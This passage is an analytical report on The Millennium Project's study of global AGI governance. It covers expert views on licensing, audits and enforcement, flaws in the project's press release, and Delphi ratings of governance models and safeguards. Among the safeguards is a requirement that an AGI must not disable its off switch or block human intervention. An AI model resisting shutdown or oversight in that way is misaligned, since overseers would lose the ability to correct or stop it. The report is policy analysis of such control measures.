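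Francesca Rossi of IBM opposed limits on research because developers also learn to align AI systems through research. She wanted auditors to look at how people use the systems instead. IBM already wrote fact sheets on how it built each model, which could help auditors. Her approach suits an AI that screens job applicants, where the harm comes from use, but it fits AGI badly because a system can be dangerous before anyone puts it to use. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so an audit of their use would have come too late.

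Contributors said a lot about audits and certification but almost nothing about licensing, which appears mainly in the appendix. This omission is significant because an audit can find a problem, but somebody also needs the power to keep the system off the market. Glenn's earlier paper had proposed making an audit a condition of a licence and attaching the audit software to the AGI so that it could keep checking after approval.

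The United States has moved towards licensing AI models without passing a licensing law. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The government has real power over releases under this system, but there are no published standards or independent auditors of the kind Beridze and Yang wanted.

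### A few developers or very many

Most of these checks are practical only if AGI needs great scale, because governments could then concentrate on a few AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers. The OECD retiree worried that AGI might not need a large increase in scale, because developers might instead find better algorithms or data, fine-tune an existing model, connect several models, or let a model improve itself with information from the internet.

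So far, frontier developers have needed to operate at great scale, which favours Mukobi's and Tallinn's proposals. But controlling later AGIs would be a different problem from controlling the first. Goertzel expected a given level of intelligence to need fewer and fewer computers over time, and the Russian Academy contributor warned that open-source models and shared computing power would make enforcement harder. Supervising a few companies could therefore give governments more time, but they would need another plan for when the technology spreads.

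The retiree took this reasoning further, arguing that the world might need a pause of 10 to 20 years if researchers concluded that nobody could make ASI safe. Governments would start by banning large data centres, then remove mainframes and powerful computers, and might finally have to destroy almost all computing capacity. The retiree admitted that this would probably cause civilisation to collapse unless people had time to return to a paper-based economy. Few governments would agree to the proposal, and it is mainly useful as a warning that control becomes much harder if they wait.

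### Fines, police and invasion

The few answers about enforcement powers varied widely. Yang listed the usual regulatory tools, such as inspections, fines and sanctions. An anonymous member of the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations wanted Interpol to enforce the rules. In one of Glenn's scenarios, Interpol freezes any AGI that fails an audit or has no licence. Interpol would need new powers to do this, because it helps national police forces work together and cannot arrest anyone itself.

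The OECD retiree would allow other countries to invade a state and replace its leaders if nothing less could stop it from building a "doomsday device". A new principle of international law would justify this by forbidding governments to create or tolerate any technology with a real chance of destroying humanity. Asked the same question, Goertzel said that controlling AGI worldwide would take "1984-style fascist enforcement", because it would mean controlling computers, and people can join decentralised computer networks from anywhere.

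Goertzel and the retiree both feared that someone could take over a powerful global regime. The retiree thought even a surveillance dictatorship "arguably preferable to extinction". Goertzel expected AGI to turn out better without heavy government control, so he saw no reason to accept the risk of such a takeover. They disagreed mainly about how likely extinction is, which also divided the other contributors.

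Invasion is also impractical against the countries most likely to build AGI, the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, so invading either could cause the kind of catastrophe the invasion was meant to prevent. The retiree's better idea for these two countries was to treat advanced AI as a matter of non-proliferation. Both might want to keep it from spreading to other countries, and they could offer those countries a share of the benefits in return.

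AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a more recent plan by Thomas Larsen and five colleagues, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a deterrence regime called "mutually assured compute destruction". The name echoes nuclear deterrence, but the targets are computers rather than cities or governments, which makes the threat more believable between nuclear powers than a threat of invasion. The plan would also make all AI research public, which would help rivals see what each other is doing but also help anyone building AI outside the deal.

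Criminals and terrorists are harder to deter than states. The retiree worried most about doomsday cults that want extinction, and hoped for a social norm so strong that neighbours would report suspicious activity. Dale Moore, a consultant to the US Department of Defense, wanted "good" AI systems to patrol for bad ones. Goertzel, who considers parts of the American, Chinese and Russian governments the largest criminal organisations in the world, wanted to open AGI to everyone, like the internet or Linux. He argued that criminals also use open networks, but good people outnumber them. Outnumbering criminals helps only if defence is about as easy as attack, and would matter little if one person with an AGI could start a pandemic.

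Enforcement could also break down for reasons outside AI. The retiree's list included a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the loss of satellites to space debris. Goertzel expected AGI to take almost everyone's job within a few years. Rich countries could pay their own citizens a basic income, but he doubted they would pay one to people elsewhere, and he predicted poverty, terrorism and war in the developing world.

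### Who would write the rules

Some contributors worried more about regulation itself. Goertzel thought large companies would capture any heavy regulation and use it to shut out smaller competitors. He had worked on AI for military intelligence for many years and expected intelligence agencies to ignore the rules. The Russian Academy contributor feared that a "global" system could quietly protect the leading country by raising barriers for the rest. Pedro Domingos cited the EU's data protection law as well-meant regulation that does more harm than good. He thought policymakers do not understand AI and listen to the people it threatens instead of the people who make it.

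Domingos and Goertzel want nearly opposite things. Domingos advised regulators to listen mostly to AI companies, which would make the regulatory capture that Goertzel feared more likely. An anonymous contributor from a Chinese IT association would go further and give big technology companies the same rights as governments in any negotiation. Beridze had good reasons to include the companies, because they know the technology and would have to comply. But they can give evidence and take part in talks without having a vote on the rules they must follow.

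Other contributors proposed safeguards. Russell wanted a regulator with technical expertise and the power to write its own detailed rules, which would address part of Domingos's complaint. Yang suggested antitrust enforcement and open-source software to keep a few companies from dominating. The OECD retiree would limit a global body to preventing extinction, give its rules expiry dates and test its design against attempts to take it over. A narrow mandate is sensible, but it is a weak safeguard for a body that can order invasions. These ideas do little to address the Russian objection. A compute ceiling, for example, would preserve the leader's advantage unless the leader also shared its technology or its profits.

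Goertzel preferred voluntary agreements among companies, universities and researchers. He expected companies to break these agreements when it suited them, but thought the agreements could at least adapt faster than treaties. The United States has tried something similar. In September 2026, AI executives gathered by President Trump signed an agreement mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

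### Starting at the UN or at home

Beridze thought any workable agreement had to begin at the UN. The OECD retiree would start with US national law, then add a deal with China, then bring in other countries as they developed advanced AI. The Russian Academy contributor expected coalitions and different rules in each region, and did not think either plan would produce a global system. Events so far most resemble the Russian prediction, with the EU and the United States taking separate approaches.

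Contributors also suggested ways to prepare a treaty before governments were ready to sign one. The contributor from the Chinese institute of international relations pointed to the Tallinn Manual, in which scholars set out how international law applies to cyber warfare. Experts could draft rules for AGI in the same way, and governments could later turn them into a treaty. Javier Del Ser proposed a network of international laboratories that would test new AGI systems in isolation and report to regulators using common methods. His proposal would help more with verification, because governments could not dismiss the laboratories' results as a rival's claims.

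In 2023 Beridze said that "no one, as far as I know," was discussing a UN convention or a UN agency on AGI. This was slightly too pessimistic even then, since Marcus, Russell and Yang all proposed something like an agency in the same study, and it is clearly out of date now. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

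On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks.

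This is close to what Beridze wanted, but it is only a request. Guterres did not propose a binding AGI treaty or an agency with inspectors, and a year is very short compared with Glenn's estimate of ten years or more for a treaty and a system to run it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate.

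## How the answers became findings and proposals

The Phase 1 report does not summarize its contributors' views. The only summary was a list of "key findings" in a press release that The Millennium Project issued on 22 August 2023. The project did not link these findings to particular answers, but the report shows who argued for and against each one.

| Finding in the press release | Main support in the answers | Main dissent |
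|---|---|---|
| AGI could arrive within a few years | Selman, Hassabis, Goertzel, Bengio, OECD retiree | Russell, Koller, Del Ser |
| Without governance, the outcome could be catastrophic | Russell, Yudkowsky, Tegmark, Leahy, OECD retiree | Goertzel, Domingos |
| No existing governance model is adequate | OECD retiree, Beridze | Marcus and Yang, who would build on the IAEA |
| Companies and governments are racing to be first | Tegmark, Tallinn, Goertzel, Russian Academy contributor | None |
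| Cooperation is essential, and shared risks may compel it | OECD retiree, Bengio, Beridze | Russian Academy contributor, Goertzel, Kelley |
| Enforcement may need military capabilities | OECD retiree | Goertzel |
| Limits on research may be needed to gain time | Tallinn, Tegmark, Yudkowsky, OECD retiree | Gates, Rossi, Kelley |
| The time left for governance is short | OECD retiree, Beridze | Fei-Fei Li |

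The OECD retiree supports seven of these eight findings. Goertzel answered more questions than the retiree, and the release quotes him, but the findings do not include his main view, that heavy government control would make AGI more dangerous.

The finding about military force has the weakest basis. Only the retiree proposed using force outright, in answers to Questions 7 and 15. The contributor who came closest to agreeing was from a Chinese IT association and wanted intervention once misuse had serious consequences, citing force in the Second World War and sanctions on North Korea as examples. The project softened the retiree's claim with "may" and "potentially", but did not tell readers that the idea came mainly from one anonymous person.

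The claim that no existing model is adequate also has a narrow basis. The retiree made it about ASI, but the release applies it to AGI. Beridze said there was "no model for AGI governance", though he thought existing treaties were worth studying.

Other findings were partly in place before anyone answered. Question 7 already assumed a race. The release calls for flexible governance that can "match and anticipate" the pace of AI. Yang and Del Ser also wanted this, but Glenn had written in February 2023 that governance should "keep up with and even anticipate" changes in AGI. The release ends with Glenn's own call for a UN convention and a UN agency to enforce it.

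A month later, Sirkka Heinonen and Paula Pättikangas presented The Millennium Project's report at the Finland Futures Research Centre and gave a very different reading of the same answers. They summarized the message of "many of the respondents" as "AGI development itself should not be regulated." According to their summary, what matters is who controls AGI and how people use it. Rossi, Goertzel and Kelley did say something similar. The release is more accurate, since Musk, Bengio, Russell, Yang and others asked for regulators, but the project took no votes, so it had no simple way to show that.

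The Finnish group also complained that the contributors were heavily male and mostly from the United States or China, and suggested analyzing the answers by background. This was fair, as Li, Koller and Rossi are among the few women on the list. The criticism was also friendly, and Heinonen later took part in Phase 2, as did Osmo Kuusi, who proposed a letter asking Finland's foreign ministry to support a UN agency for AGI, with the United States and China as possible co-chairs.

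### The altered quotation

The release quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that "the next advance could surpass human intelligence", but his entry in The Millennium Project's report has "next token prediction" instead of "the next advance". Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Sutskever was talking about this training method, and he gave no date.

A reader of the altered version would reasonably conclude that a co-founder of OpenAI expected the next breakthrough, or even the next model, to be smarter than people. The change turned an opinion about how AI learns into a warning that very little time was left, though whoever made it may only have wanted to remove a technical term.

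The release makes Sutskever's next point milder. In it he calls alignment "critical but challenging", but in the report he sees "a high probability of misalignment" and hopes that alignment will improve faster than the models' capabilities. The release is therefore not a reliable source for his exact words. The project also cut short a quotation from Nick Bostrom, just before he said that everyone should share the benefits if AGI goes well.

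### The second panel

Phase 2 was a Real-Time Delphi, an online questionnaire in which people could read each other's comments and revise their own answers until it closed. It ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Millennium Project wanted diplomats, international lawyers, futurists and ethicists to take part as well as AI experts, and its Nodes around the world recruited many of them. The project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) presents the results.

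The new panel was more international than the first. About 39% came from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America and 17% from Asia, though only 3% came from Africa. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men.

Accounts of the panel's size differ. According to the Phase 2 report, 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 gave at least one answer. The same report also says 113 gave no answers, which would leave 225. Di Berardo (2026), in *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference*, uses 225, while The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) has "335 people from 65 countries". The 335 figure is misleading because it is close to the number who signed in, about a third of whom gave no answers.

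The list of participants includes at least five Phase 1 contributors: Russell, Schroeder, Mukobi, Yang and Dan Faggella of Emerj, an AI research firm. It also includes Glenn and three other members of the project's AGI team. Together they are a small part of the panel, but some results were very close.

### Five models with similar ratings

Participants rated how effective each of five models of global governance would be, from "very low" to "very high".

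| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution (a body run jointly by governments, companies and others) working with many narrow AI systems | 51% (90 of 179) | 20% |
| UN AGI agency, with some tasks left to existing UN bodies and the WTO | 47% (85 of 184) | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% (84 of 187) | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% (75 of 180) | 36% |
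| UN AI agency with separate divisions for ANI and AGI | 41% (78 of 190) | 26% |

The project calculated the percentages in the middle column, and a few are slightly too high because it added rounded figures. The top model's correct share is 50.3%, so almost half of its raters thought it had no better than a 50/50 chance of being effective.

These ratings cannot support a ranking. The UN agency came ahead of decentralised AGI by a single favourable rating. Even in a random sample of 180 people, a result near 50% could easily be off by seven points in either direction, and this panel was not random. Participants also rated each model separately, so nobody had to choose between them. Some who commented on decentralised AGI predicted that it would happen anyway, which doesn't mean they wanted it.

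The supervised chip centres had nearly as many high ratings as the other models, but far more low ones. Critics thought that the centres would attract hackers and that countries outside the treaty could build AGI elsewhere. The TransInstitution had the fewest opponents, perhaps partly because few people knew the concept well enough to object.

The choice of models also limited what the panel could show. Marcus, Russell and Yang had all suggested something like the IAEA in Phase 1, but Phase 2 did not offer such an agency as a separate option. It did offer Glenn's own TransInstitution. Narrow AI systems would assist this body, much as Domingos wanted regulators to use "a whole battery of AIs".

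### Clearer results on safeguards

The panel also rated 41 possible requirements for AGI from 1 to 10. The project reported the share of people who gave each one a 9 or 10.

An off switch, which people could use or which would work automatically if an AGI broke its operating rules, scored 70%. This was the highest score in the first group of questions, but three other requirements did slightly better:

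- An AGI must not disable the off switch or prevent human intervention (75%).
- An AGI must identify itself as AI (74%).
- Unauthorised people or machines must not be able to operate or change it (73%).

The lowest score was 28%. Gaps this large mean more than the gaps between the models, and they are large enough to conclude that this panel cared more about being able to stop an AGI than about most of the other proposals. The panel did not show that an off switch would work. One participant warned that attackers could use it or someone could press it by mistake, and suggested shutting down parts of a system instead. Another worried about switching off an AGI that was running a health service.

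The project made little use of these scores. Its "Executive Summary of Recommendations" includes most of the requirements, whatever their score. The requirement that scored 28% is first on the list for the UN. The off switch scored 70% but has no entry of its own, and the nearest recommendation is that an AGI should not control its own power switch without an agreed procedure.

### Where the requirements came from

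The project said it used the Phase 1 answers to create Phase 2. It did not name a source for each requirement, but some are easy to trace.

Goertzel proposed an AGI with "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability". The same words appear in the questionnaire as a requirement, which scored 29%. In his answer, compassion was part of a plan that also included educating the AGI, giving it useful work and keeping it under decentralised control. It is much less useful as a separate rule, because an inspector has no obvious way to check for compassion. One participant made a similar objection and asked for something measurable.

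Beridze had recommended studying the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but warned that all of them had major drawbacks as models for AI. In Phase 2 this became a requirement to learn from their "verification mechanisms", without the warning. The biological weapons treaty was a particularly odd example because it had no formal verification system. The requirement scored only 28%, but this doesn't prove that the panel thought the treaties useless, because a participant could find the advice sensible and still not give it a 9.

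The idea of supervised chip centres did not come from Phase 1. In slides from November 2023, The Millennium Project credited it to Eliezer Yudkowsky but did not say where he had suggested it. In his Phase 1 answers, he said everyone should stop developing AGI and did not mention such centres.

The questionnaire proposed a self-pausing audit, software inside an AGI that would pause it after an unexpected or undesired action and find out "why and how it failed or caused harm". The requirement scored 55%. ChatGPT's answer to Question 19 has almost the same wording, but Glenn's paper for the European Commission already included the pause command that ChatGPT repeated, continuous auditing, and guardrails that respond to unanticipated behaviour by analysing its cause. The idea seems to have come from Glenn and the wording from ChatGPT.

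ChatGPT may have contributed more to another requirement, since its answer also proposed criteria for when an AGI may act alone and when it should check with humans. This requirement is not among the initial conditions in Glenn's paper, but it appears in the Phase 2 questionnaire, where it scored 52%, and then in the recommendations to governments.

At least ten of the 41 requirements closely match conditions that Glenn listed in February 2023. They include an off switch, a log like a flight recorder, a ban on subliminal manipulation, and human supervision when an AGI copies itself. Phase 2 was therefore largely a test of his list, with additions from the contributors. The overlap doesn't make the proposals bad, but the project should have told readers which ones came from the 55 experts.

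### How licensing became central

Phase 1 contributors said almost nothing about licensing, but four of the six questions on requirements in Phase 2 were about a UN agency that would certify national licensing of non-military AGI. Under this plan, a developer would have to prove to an auditor that its system was safe before getting a national licence. The UN agency would check the country's licensing procedures, and inspections and automatic audits would continue afterwards. The project sometimes wrote of certifying the licence itself, so it is unclear whether the UN would examine every AGI or only each country's procedures.

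Because the questions assumed this system, participants mostly rated its details. When national licensing procedures were listed as a separate requirement, only 39% rated them 9 or 10, which placed them fifth of the seven items in that group. Compliance with a possible UN convention got those ratings from 57%. Licensing became the study's central proposal mainly because Glenn and his team built the questionnaire around it.

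Several participants noticed that the word "non-military" left out military AGI. One asked how a civilian agency could control AGI in military hands, and another expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research. Others liked the plan and compared it to aviation, where each country licenses its own pilots and aircraft but follows internationally coordinated rules.

Military enforcement appeared in the press release but was not among the 41 requirements. The toughest measure, a power to intercept chip deliveries and regulate the electricity use of "serious repeat offenders", scored 38%.

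In June 2024 the project took the plan to US policymakers. Its *Briefing Sheet on Governaning AGI June 2024* (2024) calls for a draft law to authorise national licensing, with the US standards institute NIST running simulations to test an AGI's safety before it is licensed. It also proposes that willing countries draft a UN convention with separate sections for ANI and AGI. This split resembles that of the two-division agency, which had come last in Phase 2.

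### The book, the UN panel and the 2026 report

*Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025), published by De Gruyter, presents the results of both phases. The first part covers the Phase 1 views, with a chapter for every question except the one about priorities among values, and the second part covers the Delphi results. The publisher advertises the latest thinking "from 300 AGI experts", although the project deliberately recruited many people from other fields.

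Glenn also chaired a panel on AGI for the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former presidents of the Assembly that cannot make UN policy. Glenn, in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, calls for a special session of the Assembly on AGI to consider four measures:

- an observatory to track progress and warn governments
- an international system of best practices and certification
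- a framework convention with stricter rules for riskier systems
- a study of whether a UN AGI agency is feasible

The last of these is much more cautious than the 2023 press release, in which Glenn said the world needed such an agency to keep superintelligence under control. A feasibility study is sensible because Phase 1 established so little about enforcement.

In Phase 1, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology cited the figure on extinction from AI Impacts' survey of researchers. In the same article, Glenn mistakenly says that the center, which he calls the "Center for Human Technology", carried out the survey.

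The 2026 report combines the first two phases with a third, a set of five scenarios for the years up to 2035. Di Berardo lists them as "Humanity Gets Lucky", "ASI Awakens", "Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister", "UN AGI Governance" and "Too Little, Too Late". The scenarios develop several earlier themes, including decentralised AGI, legal rights for machines and a UN-led system. When Ibon Zugasti, the project's deputy director, presented the report in October 2026, he again asked for a UN convention, international certification and a UN agency.
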